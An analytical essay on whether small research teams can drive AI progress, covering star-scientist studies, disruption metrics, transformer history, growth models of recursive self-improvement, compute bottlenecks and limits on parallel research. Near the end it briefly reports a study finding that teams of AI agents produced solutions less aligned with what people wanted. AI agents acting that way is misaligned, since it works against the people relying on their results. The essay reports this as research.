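Even when research is done in teams, some members may matter far more than others. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) tried to measure this in a way that didn't depend on who chose to work with whom. It studied 112 eminent life scientists, or "stars", in the United States who had died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 pairings of one of these stars with a faculty coauthor, and compared the coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who lived.

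The colleagues' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. Colleagues who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than others, so Azoulay and his coauthors conclude that the colleagues had lost a source of ideas. Recent and close collaborators should have lost the most if the stars had mainly supplied a skill that their teams then lacked, but the difference was small and could have been chance. Whether the star was well connected to funders also made little difference.

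The average star had 47 such coauthors. A loss of 5 to 8% of each coauthor's output adds up to the output of two to four colleagues, in addition to the loss of the star's own work and any effect on students. That is a large effect for one person, but far from enough to bring a field to a halt.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published much less in these fields afterwards, but everyone else published 8.6% more, and the newcomers' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge leading scientists in their own field. A leading scientist can evidently speed up one line of work while holding back others, and a project built around one leader would run the same risk.

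### Do small teams do more original work?

A well-known argument for small groups is that they start new directions and large groups follow them up. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a draft of a paper that *Nature* published in 2019, tested this on 42 million articles, 1.3 million patents and 26,900 software projects. James Evans later co-wrote the argument that every leap in intelligence was social, so he has no general preference for lone researchers.

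They measured how far a paper "disrupts" its field, meaning that later authors cite it and stop citing the work it was based on. The score is

**D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)**

where N_F counts later papers that cite only the paper itself, N_B those that cite both it and at least one of its references, and N_R those that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1. If ten later papers cite only the paper, four cite both and six cite only its references, D is 6/20, or 0.3.

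Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70% for articles, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter.

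The result for articles now looks doubtful. Huang and Xie (2026) point out in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that large teams cite more references, and that a longer reference list lowers the score by itself. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.3 had also cited a few famous works. Two of the ten papers that cited it alone might now count as citing both it and its references, and twenty more papers might count as citing only its references. The score would drop to 2/40, or 0.05, although the discovery is the same.

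Huang and Xie analyzed 47 million publications. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They then scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. This measure picked out prize-winning and other celebrated papers better than the old one, and also gave large teams higher scores. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers from the same fields and decades.

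Huang and Xie's explanation is simple and the reversal is hard to dismiss, even though deleting references changes more than the length of the list, as they acknowledge, and Nobel Prizes partly reward experiments that only a large group could afford. Comparing papers by the same scientist doesn't obviously support the earlier result, because that scientist may well cite more references when writing with more people.

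Their analysis doesn't cover patents or software. Software is the closest of the three to AI research, but the original evidence for software is also the weakest, since 69% of the projects had the maximum score. Citation counts give little support to the view that small teams are better at finding new directions in AI.

### Two large steps in language models

Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in AI training efficiency to changes whose benefits grow with scale. To work out how much each change contributed, they trained small models with and without particular improvements, then extended the trends to the amounts of compute in use in 2023.

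| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs, the main earlier design, to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

These gains multiply, so it is natural to divide the credit by their logarithms. The first two changes account for log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88%. The smaller improvements also overlapped. In small models, multiplying their separate effects and that of the switch from LSTMs predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

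A small team would hope to find a few big improvements, but the value of such improvements has depended heavily on compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times as much to reach a better level, and perhaps 77 times as much at the budgets of 2017. As companies spent more, the gains from this 2017 idea grew, which appears in the statistics as continuing algorithmic progress even in years when nobody found anything comparable.

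The second step shows how experiments that are too small can mislead good researchers. In 2020 ten authors, most of them at OpenAI, published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. The rules favored larger models too strongly, partly because the test models had been small. A group of 22 at DeepMind corrected the rules in 2022 after training models at larger scales.

These estimates are less precise than they look in the table. Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the trend for LSTMs would change the 352 substantially. They can't explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the estimate of 22,000. They ran no experiments on data, and their analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite a September 2026 article by Patel and a coauthor that attributes most recent progress in pretraining to data. If that's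 right, progress since 2023 may have come less from single brilliant ideas and more from patiently collecting and filtering text, which suits a large organization.

### Eight authors and what they used

Eight people working at Google introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. In a transformer, every word can draw directly on every other word, which lets chips process a whole passage at once.

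A note in "Attention Is All You Need" lists each author's contribution. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the word-by-word design with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first Transformer models, and Noam Shazeer proposed several of the central mechanisms. Niki Parmar, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez and Łukasz Kaiser tested many variants and wrote much of the software. As in the microprocessor story, one person suggested the idea and several people worked out the invention.

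The transformer combined parts that others had made. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to a word-by-word translation system. The shortcut connections that make deep networks trainable came from image recognition research at Microsoft, and a technique for keeping a network's internal values in a stable range came from the University of Toronto. Other researchers were working on the same problem at around the same time. A month before the transformer paper appeared, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also abandoned word-by-word reading but replaced it with a different method.

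The largest Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in three and a half days on eight chips. A small team with good colleagues and modest equipment could therefore make the most valuable single advance in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Exploiting that advance took far more people. OpenAI's first GPT paper had four authors in 2018, the GPT-3 paper had 31 in 2020, and the GPT-4 report credited more than 200 people in 2023.

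### Staff numbers and departures

The companies grew as well. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, before its largest expansion. DeepSeek, the best example of a small staff keeping up with much larger ones, had roughly 200 when it released DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024, but it also had its own data centers and could study what others had published. Investors thought a tiny group might matter, but that it would need a lot of money. In September 2024 they put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and had about ten employees, partly so that it could buy computing power.

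If a few people are responsible for most of a laboratory's progress, that progress should slow when they leave. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, most of them to start companies, and Google went on training leading models without them. But in 2024 it agreed to a licensing deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that brought back one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, with some of his colleagues. The price suggests that Google did not think researchers were interchangeable, though Google may have been wrong.

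In 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other top researchers were leaving to found Discovery Loop. The company aims to automate machine-learning research, and to improve its own AI designs first. The same year, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

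Nobody has measured how these departures affected the laboratories' results, and it would be hard to do because researchers choose when to leave, often because a project is failing or has just succeeded. The stars whom Azoulay and colleagues studied, by contrast, died without warning. Researchers who leave take their expertise with them but not the laboratory's computing power. Even the very distinguished group at Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, gets computing power from Google, according to Axios.

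### Fourie's model of the shrinking team

Fourie (2026) argues in *AI and the Research Team* that AI will first enlarge research teams and then shrink them. He was the paper's only author and had a good deal of help from Claude and GPT models.

A laboratory in his model has one leader, whose judgment C is fixed, and buys an amount X of "execution", such as coding, experiments and proofs. Its output is C^(1−β) X^β, where β, between 0 and 1, measures how much execution contributes. AI does a share s of the execution tasks at a fraction r of what a person would cost. As s rises, execution gets cheaper and the laboratory takes on more of it, which creates work for people. But people also do a smaller share of each project. At first the growth wins, provided r is less than β. In a field where AI can eventually do every execution task, the number of people peaks when

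**s\* = (β − r) / (β(1 − r))**

With β at 0.6 and r at 0.1, this is 0.5/0.54, or about 93%. The same values show how late the decline comes:

| Share of tasks done by AI | Execution, compared with the start | People besides the leader, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

Even when AI does 99% of the tasks, the laboratory employs more people than it did at the start. Its staff falls below the original number only after AI does about 99.7% of the tasks, and at 100% the leader is the only person left. On this account, a research team can seem as if it will always need more people until shortly before it needs almost none.

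The early growth depends on a rising budget. At the peak, the laboratory in this example spends about fifteen times its original budget, because in the model someone will pay for any work worth more than it costs. With a fixed budget and the same cost figures, the number of people would fall from the beginning. The model also has no separate terms for experimental compute or for improvement in the AI's own judgment.

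Fourie estimates the date of the peak from measurements of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, assuming that research tasks are similar enough. If laboratories adopted each new ability immediately, the median date would be early 2027, with a 90% range from 2026 to 2028. Allowing for delays moves the median to mid-2028 and the range to 2027–2029. Both forecasts assume that laboratories eventually give AI every task it can do. If adoption instead levels off between 80% and 100%, the peak occurs in only about half of his simulations.

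Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints to see whether author lists had grown faster among those who do less physical work, as the early part of his model predicts. Through December 2025 the estimate was 0.19, with a standard error of 0.26, which is the opposite sign from his prediction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Provisional figures through June 2026 show no effect either. He attributes the December result to timing, since a survey in early 2026 found that only 20% of quantitative social scientists used coding agents regularly, and most of the increase had come since late December. That explanation is reasonable, but the model has no positive evidence yet. He plans the real test for 2030, using papers through 2029 in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science.

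Fourie does not expect AI to be among the first fields where team size peaks. He ranked thirty fields by how little physical work their papers involved, as a rough guide to how many tasks will always need a person, and AI came tenth. With β at 0.6 and r at 0.1, only the first seven fields fall below the 7.4% cutoff, under which teams eventually shrink. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that AI research teams will grow toward a limit and stay there. But Fourie treats the scores more as a ranking than a measurement, and a small change in β or r would move the cutoff.

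## How research effort turns into faster progress

Fourie's model predicts how many people a laboratory will employ, but not how fast its research will go. Economists who study the speed of AI progress mostly start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. (Benjamin Jones, who wrote about the burden of knowledge, is a different economist.) Charles Jones's model leaves out nearly everything about how researchers work, but it shows what has to be true for AI research to keep speeding itself up.

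### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency. When A doubles, half as much training compute is enough to reach the same level of ability. Let L be the amount of research labor. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

**L^λ × A^(−β)**

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them try the same things or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A slows the same group of researchers by about a quarter.

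The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. If the researchers duplicated none of each other's work (λ = 1), β was about 0.2.

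How much slower a smaller team progresses depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, a team with a tenth of the researchers works at √0.1, or about a third, of the speed, so it takes about three times as long to reach any given level of A. It would take ten times as long if λ were 1, but only twice as long if λ were 0.3. The more the members of a large group duplicate each other's work, the less a small team loses by being small. These figures apply to a team that works entirely alone; a team that can copy everyone else's published results falls behind only on what the others keep secret.

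Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked ten times slower. With λ at 0.5, the slower researchers would make less progress. A tenth as many people would progress at about a third of the current speed, because they would duplicate less of each other's work. Today's researchers working ten times slower would duplicate as much as they do now, so progress would fall to a tenth. By the same reasoning, one AI researcher running at ten times normal speed would make faster progress than ten copies at normal speed, as long as thinking is the only thing that takes time.

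### When AI supplies the labor

Now suppose that AI can do all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed.

1. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A.
2. Putting A in place of L, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β).
3. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down.

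The condition for acceleration is therefore **r = λ/β > 1**, where r is the returns to research effort. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise in step with A^β, so r is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Two examples, both starting with a doubling that takes six months, show how much depends on small differences:

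| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 11 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 13 days | 22 months |
| All twenty doublings | 43 months | 21 years |

In the first example, all later doublings together take only three more months, so A would reach infinity after about 46 months. Nobody expects this to happen, and the result shows only that the model must break down before then.

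The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly it accelerates. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, rather than 0.87 times.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either, because full automation could begin with a large jump in labor. Suppose it takes a laboratory from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of 2 million, the low end of the range that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI. With λ at 0.4, progress would at first be 1,000^0.4, or about 16, times as fast as before. Ten doublings that take seven years in the second example would then take about five months. Progress would slow throughout those months but would still be eight times as fast at the end as it was before automation. This calculation assumes, as the model does, that a thousand times as many researchers could be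 useful at once without any more chips for their experiments.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of AI. If growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

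Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. According to Chan and colleagues, if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort more directly, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. Compute made up roughly two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight, which makes total effort grow about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.95 (log 3 / log 3.2). This estimate suggests that language-model research would narrowly fail to accelerate once AI did all of it, whereas the estimate based on counting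 papers suggests that it would accelerate.

Both measures leave out work done elsewhere, even though language models use ideas from computer vision and OpenAI uses ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that software improved at a steady pace, though progress may have accelerated with reasoning models.

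The model itself may be a bigger problem. Jones designed it for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold. It also sets no limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, a gap that Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* tries to fill. And it represents better AI as more researchers, not smarter ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of a model as weak as GPT-2 would be of little use. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one who is twice as smart, so the true returns could be much higher or lower than these estimates.

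### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks anyone who predicts explosive growth bears the burden of proof and hasn't met it. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish in the shallows are caught first and those left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Using AI researchers wouldn't help, he argues, because the problems are just as hard whoever works on them. Even a small loss of productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

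Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues, reply that the growth model already includes diminishing returns, which β measures. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research effort produces, but in an intelligence explosion the effort grows too. After twenty doublings in the first example above, progress is 256 times harder. But the workforce has grown a millionfold, which would by itself make progress 4,096 times faster, even after allowing for duplicated effort. Both effects compound, and r determines which grows faster.

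Thorstad's example of computer chips counts against his argument. Transistor counts doubled twenty-one times while research effort doubled about four times, so r, the number of output doublings per doubling of effort, was about 5. Progress in chips didn't accelerate explosively, because better chips did not automatically bring more researchers.

His better argument is that rapid growth would have to last. In 1960, shortly before the growth rate of world population peaked, a famous model projected an infinite population by 2026. Similarly, an r of 1.5 over the past decade doesn't show that r will stay above 1 for the next twenty doublings. This matters most for the hypothesis he attacks, in which AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but compressing a few years of progress into a few months requires r to stay high for much less time.

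Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether progress looks linear or exponential often depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026) rightly points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

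Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly treats the effect of AI as dependent on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In AI research, the most obvious bottleneck is compute.

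### Whether thinking can replace compute

If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people used before, the pace of progress depends largely on whether extra thought can make up for having fewer experiments per researcher. Researchers might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. But they might also run out of ideas they can judge without a large test.

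Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labor eventually adds almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case:

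- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research spending must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

Ho and Whitfill put labor's share at about a third, so in the middle case r would have to be above 3. Equivalently, multiplying their r estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by that share gives between 0.4 and 0.6.

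Even if σ is below 1, progress could speed up a great deal before compute stopped it. A common formula for research effort, with equal weights on compute K and labor L, is

**F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

where ρ is negative for complements and σ is 1/(1 − ρ). Start with K and L both equal to 1, so that F is 1. If L then grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 32. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, likewise gets a maximum speedup of about 30 for this value. At that speed, a year of progress would take 12 days. With ρ at −1, the limit is only 2. These correspond to a σ of 0.83 and 0.5, so knowing that labor and compute are complements is not enough. Someone would have to measure how strongly they depend on each other.

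Whitfill and Wu tried to do this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by shifting heavily toward compute, then compute and researchers are probably substitutes. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion.

But the models also got larger. A laboratory with a hundred times as much research compute can run no more full-scale experiments than before if each one uses a hundred times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw compute. The result was a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without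 more experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The first uses somewhat better data, but accounting for training compute reversed its result, which shouldn't have changed at all if the model were right. The second has a more serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this assumption holds constant the number of full-scale experiments, which is one of the two inputs they were trying to compare.

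Small experiments may offer a way around the bottleneck. If results at a thousandth of full scale carry over reliably, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. A fixed advantage wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at learning from small tests could keep easing the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that people can already predict some results from very small models. But 2025 research from Epoch AI suggests that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm, which fits what Gundlach and colleagues found about the transformer.

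If compute is the main limit on progress, a small team with many chips is at little disadvantage against a rival with more staff. A small team with few chips would be much worse off, however clever its AI researchers were.

### More than one loop

Cunningham and colleagues extend the growth model by separating efficiency from ability. In their version, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the three links, and progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if the product is above 1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and fill in the links as follows:

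1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research effort is about 1.
2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too optimistic, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point.

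The gain per point could have risen recently, which an average would not show. If, for example, productivity had doubled over the last four of the 16 points, the latest gains would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably increasing.

The threshold is also uncertain. The nine economists assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold yearly growth for the whole process of building a model. That estimate would put the return to research effort at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% they observe. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out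 a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose building a model involves two kinds of work that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that work a thousand times more efficient, the total compute needed would fall by only about half, so overall efficiency would roughly double and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without improving as fast at work that is harder to judge.

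Other feedback loops could make up for a weak one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that help each other, together with an economy that funds more research as it grows. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up invention in its own field by 0.6% and in the other field by 0.5%. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, since 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, invention in each speeds up by 1.1%, so the two can keep accelerating together.

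In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields produces infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The result makes an intelligence explosion seem more likely, but it also makes it seem less likely that a small team would produce one. Hardware research needs chip factories, and the economic loop needs customers and investors, so an explosion that depends on hardware research and the economic loop would involve a large part of the economy.

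### How long each round takes

All of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord points out that AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a better system before it can do any research. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and thinks most earlier work has neglected it.

His argument is clearest in an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years, so computer speed would become infinite after four years. If every round took at least a month, however, there would be at most 48 rounds in four years, and any finite gain per round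 would leave speed finite.

Ord proves that growth of this kind becomes infinite in a finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. A very large gain per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. He thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, so he expects growth to be faster than exponential only for a time, if at all. As AI takes over research, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a fast exponential, and it levels off when the software approaches some limit.

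Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If no round can be shorter than three months and each one doubles efficiency, the time per doubling in the first example above would fall from six months to three by the sixth round and then stay there. Twenty doublings would take 68 months instead of 43, and progress would never be more than twice as fast as at the start, which would hardly be an explosion. But three months is not a firm limit on the time per doubling, because laboratories can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and a round might bring much more than one doubling.

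Like Thorstad, Ord doubts that anyone can extrapolate an explosion from a short stretch of data. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite if the pattern continues. An r above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is decisive, because r can change. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report how long their rounds take. He also warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress each year.

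The length of a round also affects how far one project could get ahead. Suppose two laboratories follow the path in the first example, one six months behind the other, and neither copies anything. After the first six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient as its rival's. If rounds can keep shrinking, the leader's software is more than 200 times as efficient by its twentieth doubling. If rounds never get shorter than three months and each brings one doubling, the gap stops growing once the leader's software is four times as efficient.

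## Whether many copies of one AI system can replace varied human talent

Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer could run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers. The estimate depends on how many tokens a model produces in a researcher's working day, a count that comes from seven machine-learning engineering problems that a computer can score. Deciding which problem to work on may take much more or much less thought than solving one of these.

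For a small team, the most important assumption is that the contributions of many copies add up. Twenty million copies of one model might keep trying the same few things, without the variety that different educations and habits would give twenty million people. Chan and colleagues also point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

### How much research can happen at once

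A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can at least double output by doing everything twice. Research doesn't work this way, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The usual growth model allows for some duplicated effort, but each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, which implies that enough researchers could make any advance in an afternoon.

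Trammell thinks this is implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers to the staff wouldn't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

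He calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps people or machines divide research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one of his examples. If N is the amount of research input and P is the most that current parallelization technology can put to use, then

**effective research effort = min(N, P)**

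A laboratory with 20 million AI researchers and a P of 50,000 gets no more done than one with 50,000. Trammell thinks N has usually been the smaller number in the past, so economists could ignore P. Full automation could raise N so quickly that P becomes the limit. He distinguishes three cases:

- P grows at least as fast as research inputs. The limit then makes no difference, and the usual conclusions about an explosion hold.
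- P grows faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but the pace doesn't keep rising.

The exact boundaries depend on the rest of the model. In the simple growth model, AI labor rises in proportion to software efficiency, A. Suppose the workforce has already reached the limit, and P rises only in proportion to A^φ, with φ below 1. Progress then accelerates only if **φ × r > 1**, where r is the returns to research effort. In the earlier example, where r was 1.5, each doubling of efficiency took 0.87 times as long as the last. If φ is 0.8, each doubling takes 0.95 times as long as the last, and if φ is two thirds, every doubling takes the same time.

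Nobody knows the value of φ. In Trammell's model, a historical r below 1 still means that software research can't explode on a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 no longer shows that it will. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

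### Waiting for results

One reason for a limit is that experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth. A training run adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but it takes faster chips or better methods to shorten a run that must go through all its steps.

Researchers also use one result to choose the next experiment. Suppose an investigation takes ten experiments in a row, each lasting two days, and each result points to one of two possible next experiments. One agent needs twenty days. A laboratory with enough chips could finish in two days by simultaneously running every experiment that might be needed, but that would take 1,023 experiments instead of ten. An investigation with thirty steps would take about a billion. Extra computing power can save time, but the number of experiments roughly doubles with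 each added step.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and treats insight as serial, so that adding more agents doesn't help at all with new architectures or theories. Faster thinking would still help, since a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of insights into less than four days. This would favor Good's single fast machine over many copies.

The claim seems too strong. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and a world with more mathematicians might have had it sooner. More people can raise the chance that somebody has the next insight early, even if they can't skip the insights it depends on. But they must differ in some useful way, or they will all get stuck in the same place.

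### Dividing up the work

Suppose a problem has 100 approaches worth trying, and each agent tries one. If the agents choose at random without consulting each other, the expected number of different approaches that n agents try is

**100 × (1 − 0.99^n)**

Ten agents try between nine and ten different approaches, so they waste little effort. A hundred agents try only about 63, and a thousand try nearly all of them, but at least 900 of the thousand repeat someone else's work. Some repetition is useful for checking results, but running every experiment ten times is unnecessary.

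A list of assignments would let the first hundred agents cover everything, but the other 900 would still have to wait until the results lead to something new to try. In Trammell's terms, better coordination raises P from 63 to 100, and only new knowledge can raise it further.

Copies of an AI system should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know about the project, and all of them can read the same code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. The copies also presumably won't leave to found a competitor, as many of Google's researchers did. He cites growth models in which this alone would speed up technological progress tremendously.

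Even copies of one AI system need a good way to share what they learn. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried several in the Anthropic experiment of April 2026, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Keyword search of a shared database worked less well than putting all the findings into each agent's workspace. An agent that relies on search finds only what it thinks to look for, so it can miss useful findings it would have come across by browsing.

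*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, another project from Anthropic, found that teams of AI agents produced more effective solutions than single agents did, but that these solutions were less in line with what people wanted. Teamwork among AI systems may therefore make the results harder to trust.

### Copies with the same blind spots

The agents in the example above chose at random. If they were copies of one model, and 80% of their choices fell on the same five approaches, a hundred of them would try only about 23 different approaches. It would take roughly 450 copies to try the 63 approaches that a hundred agents cover when they choose at random.

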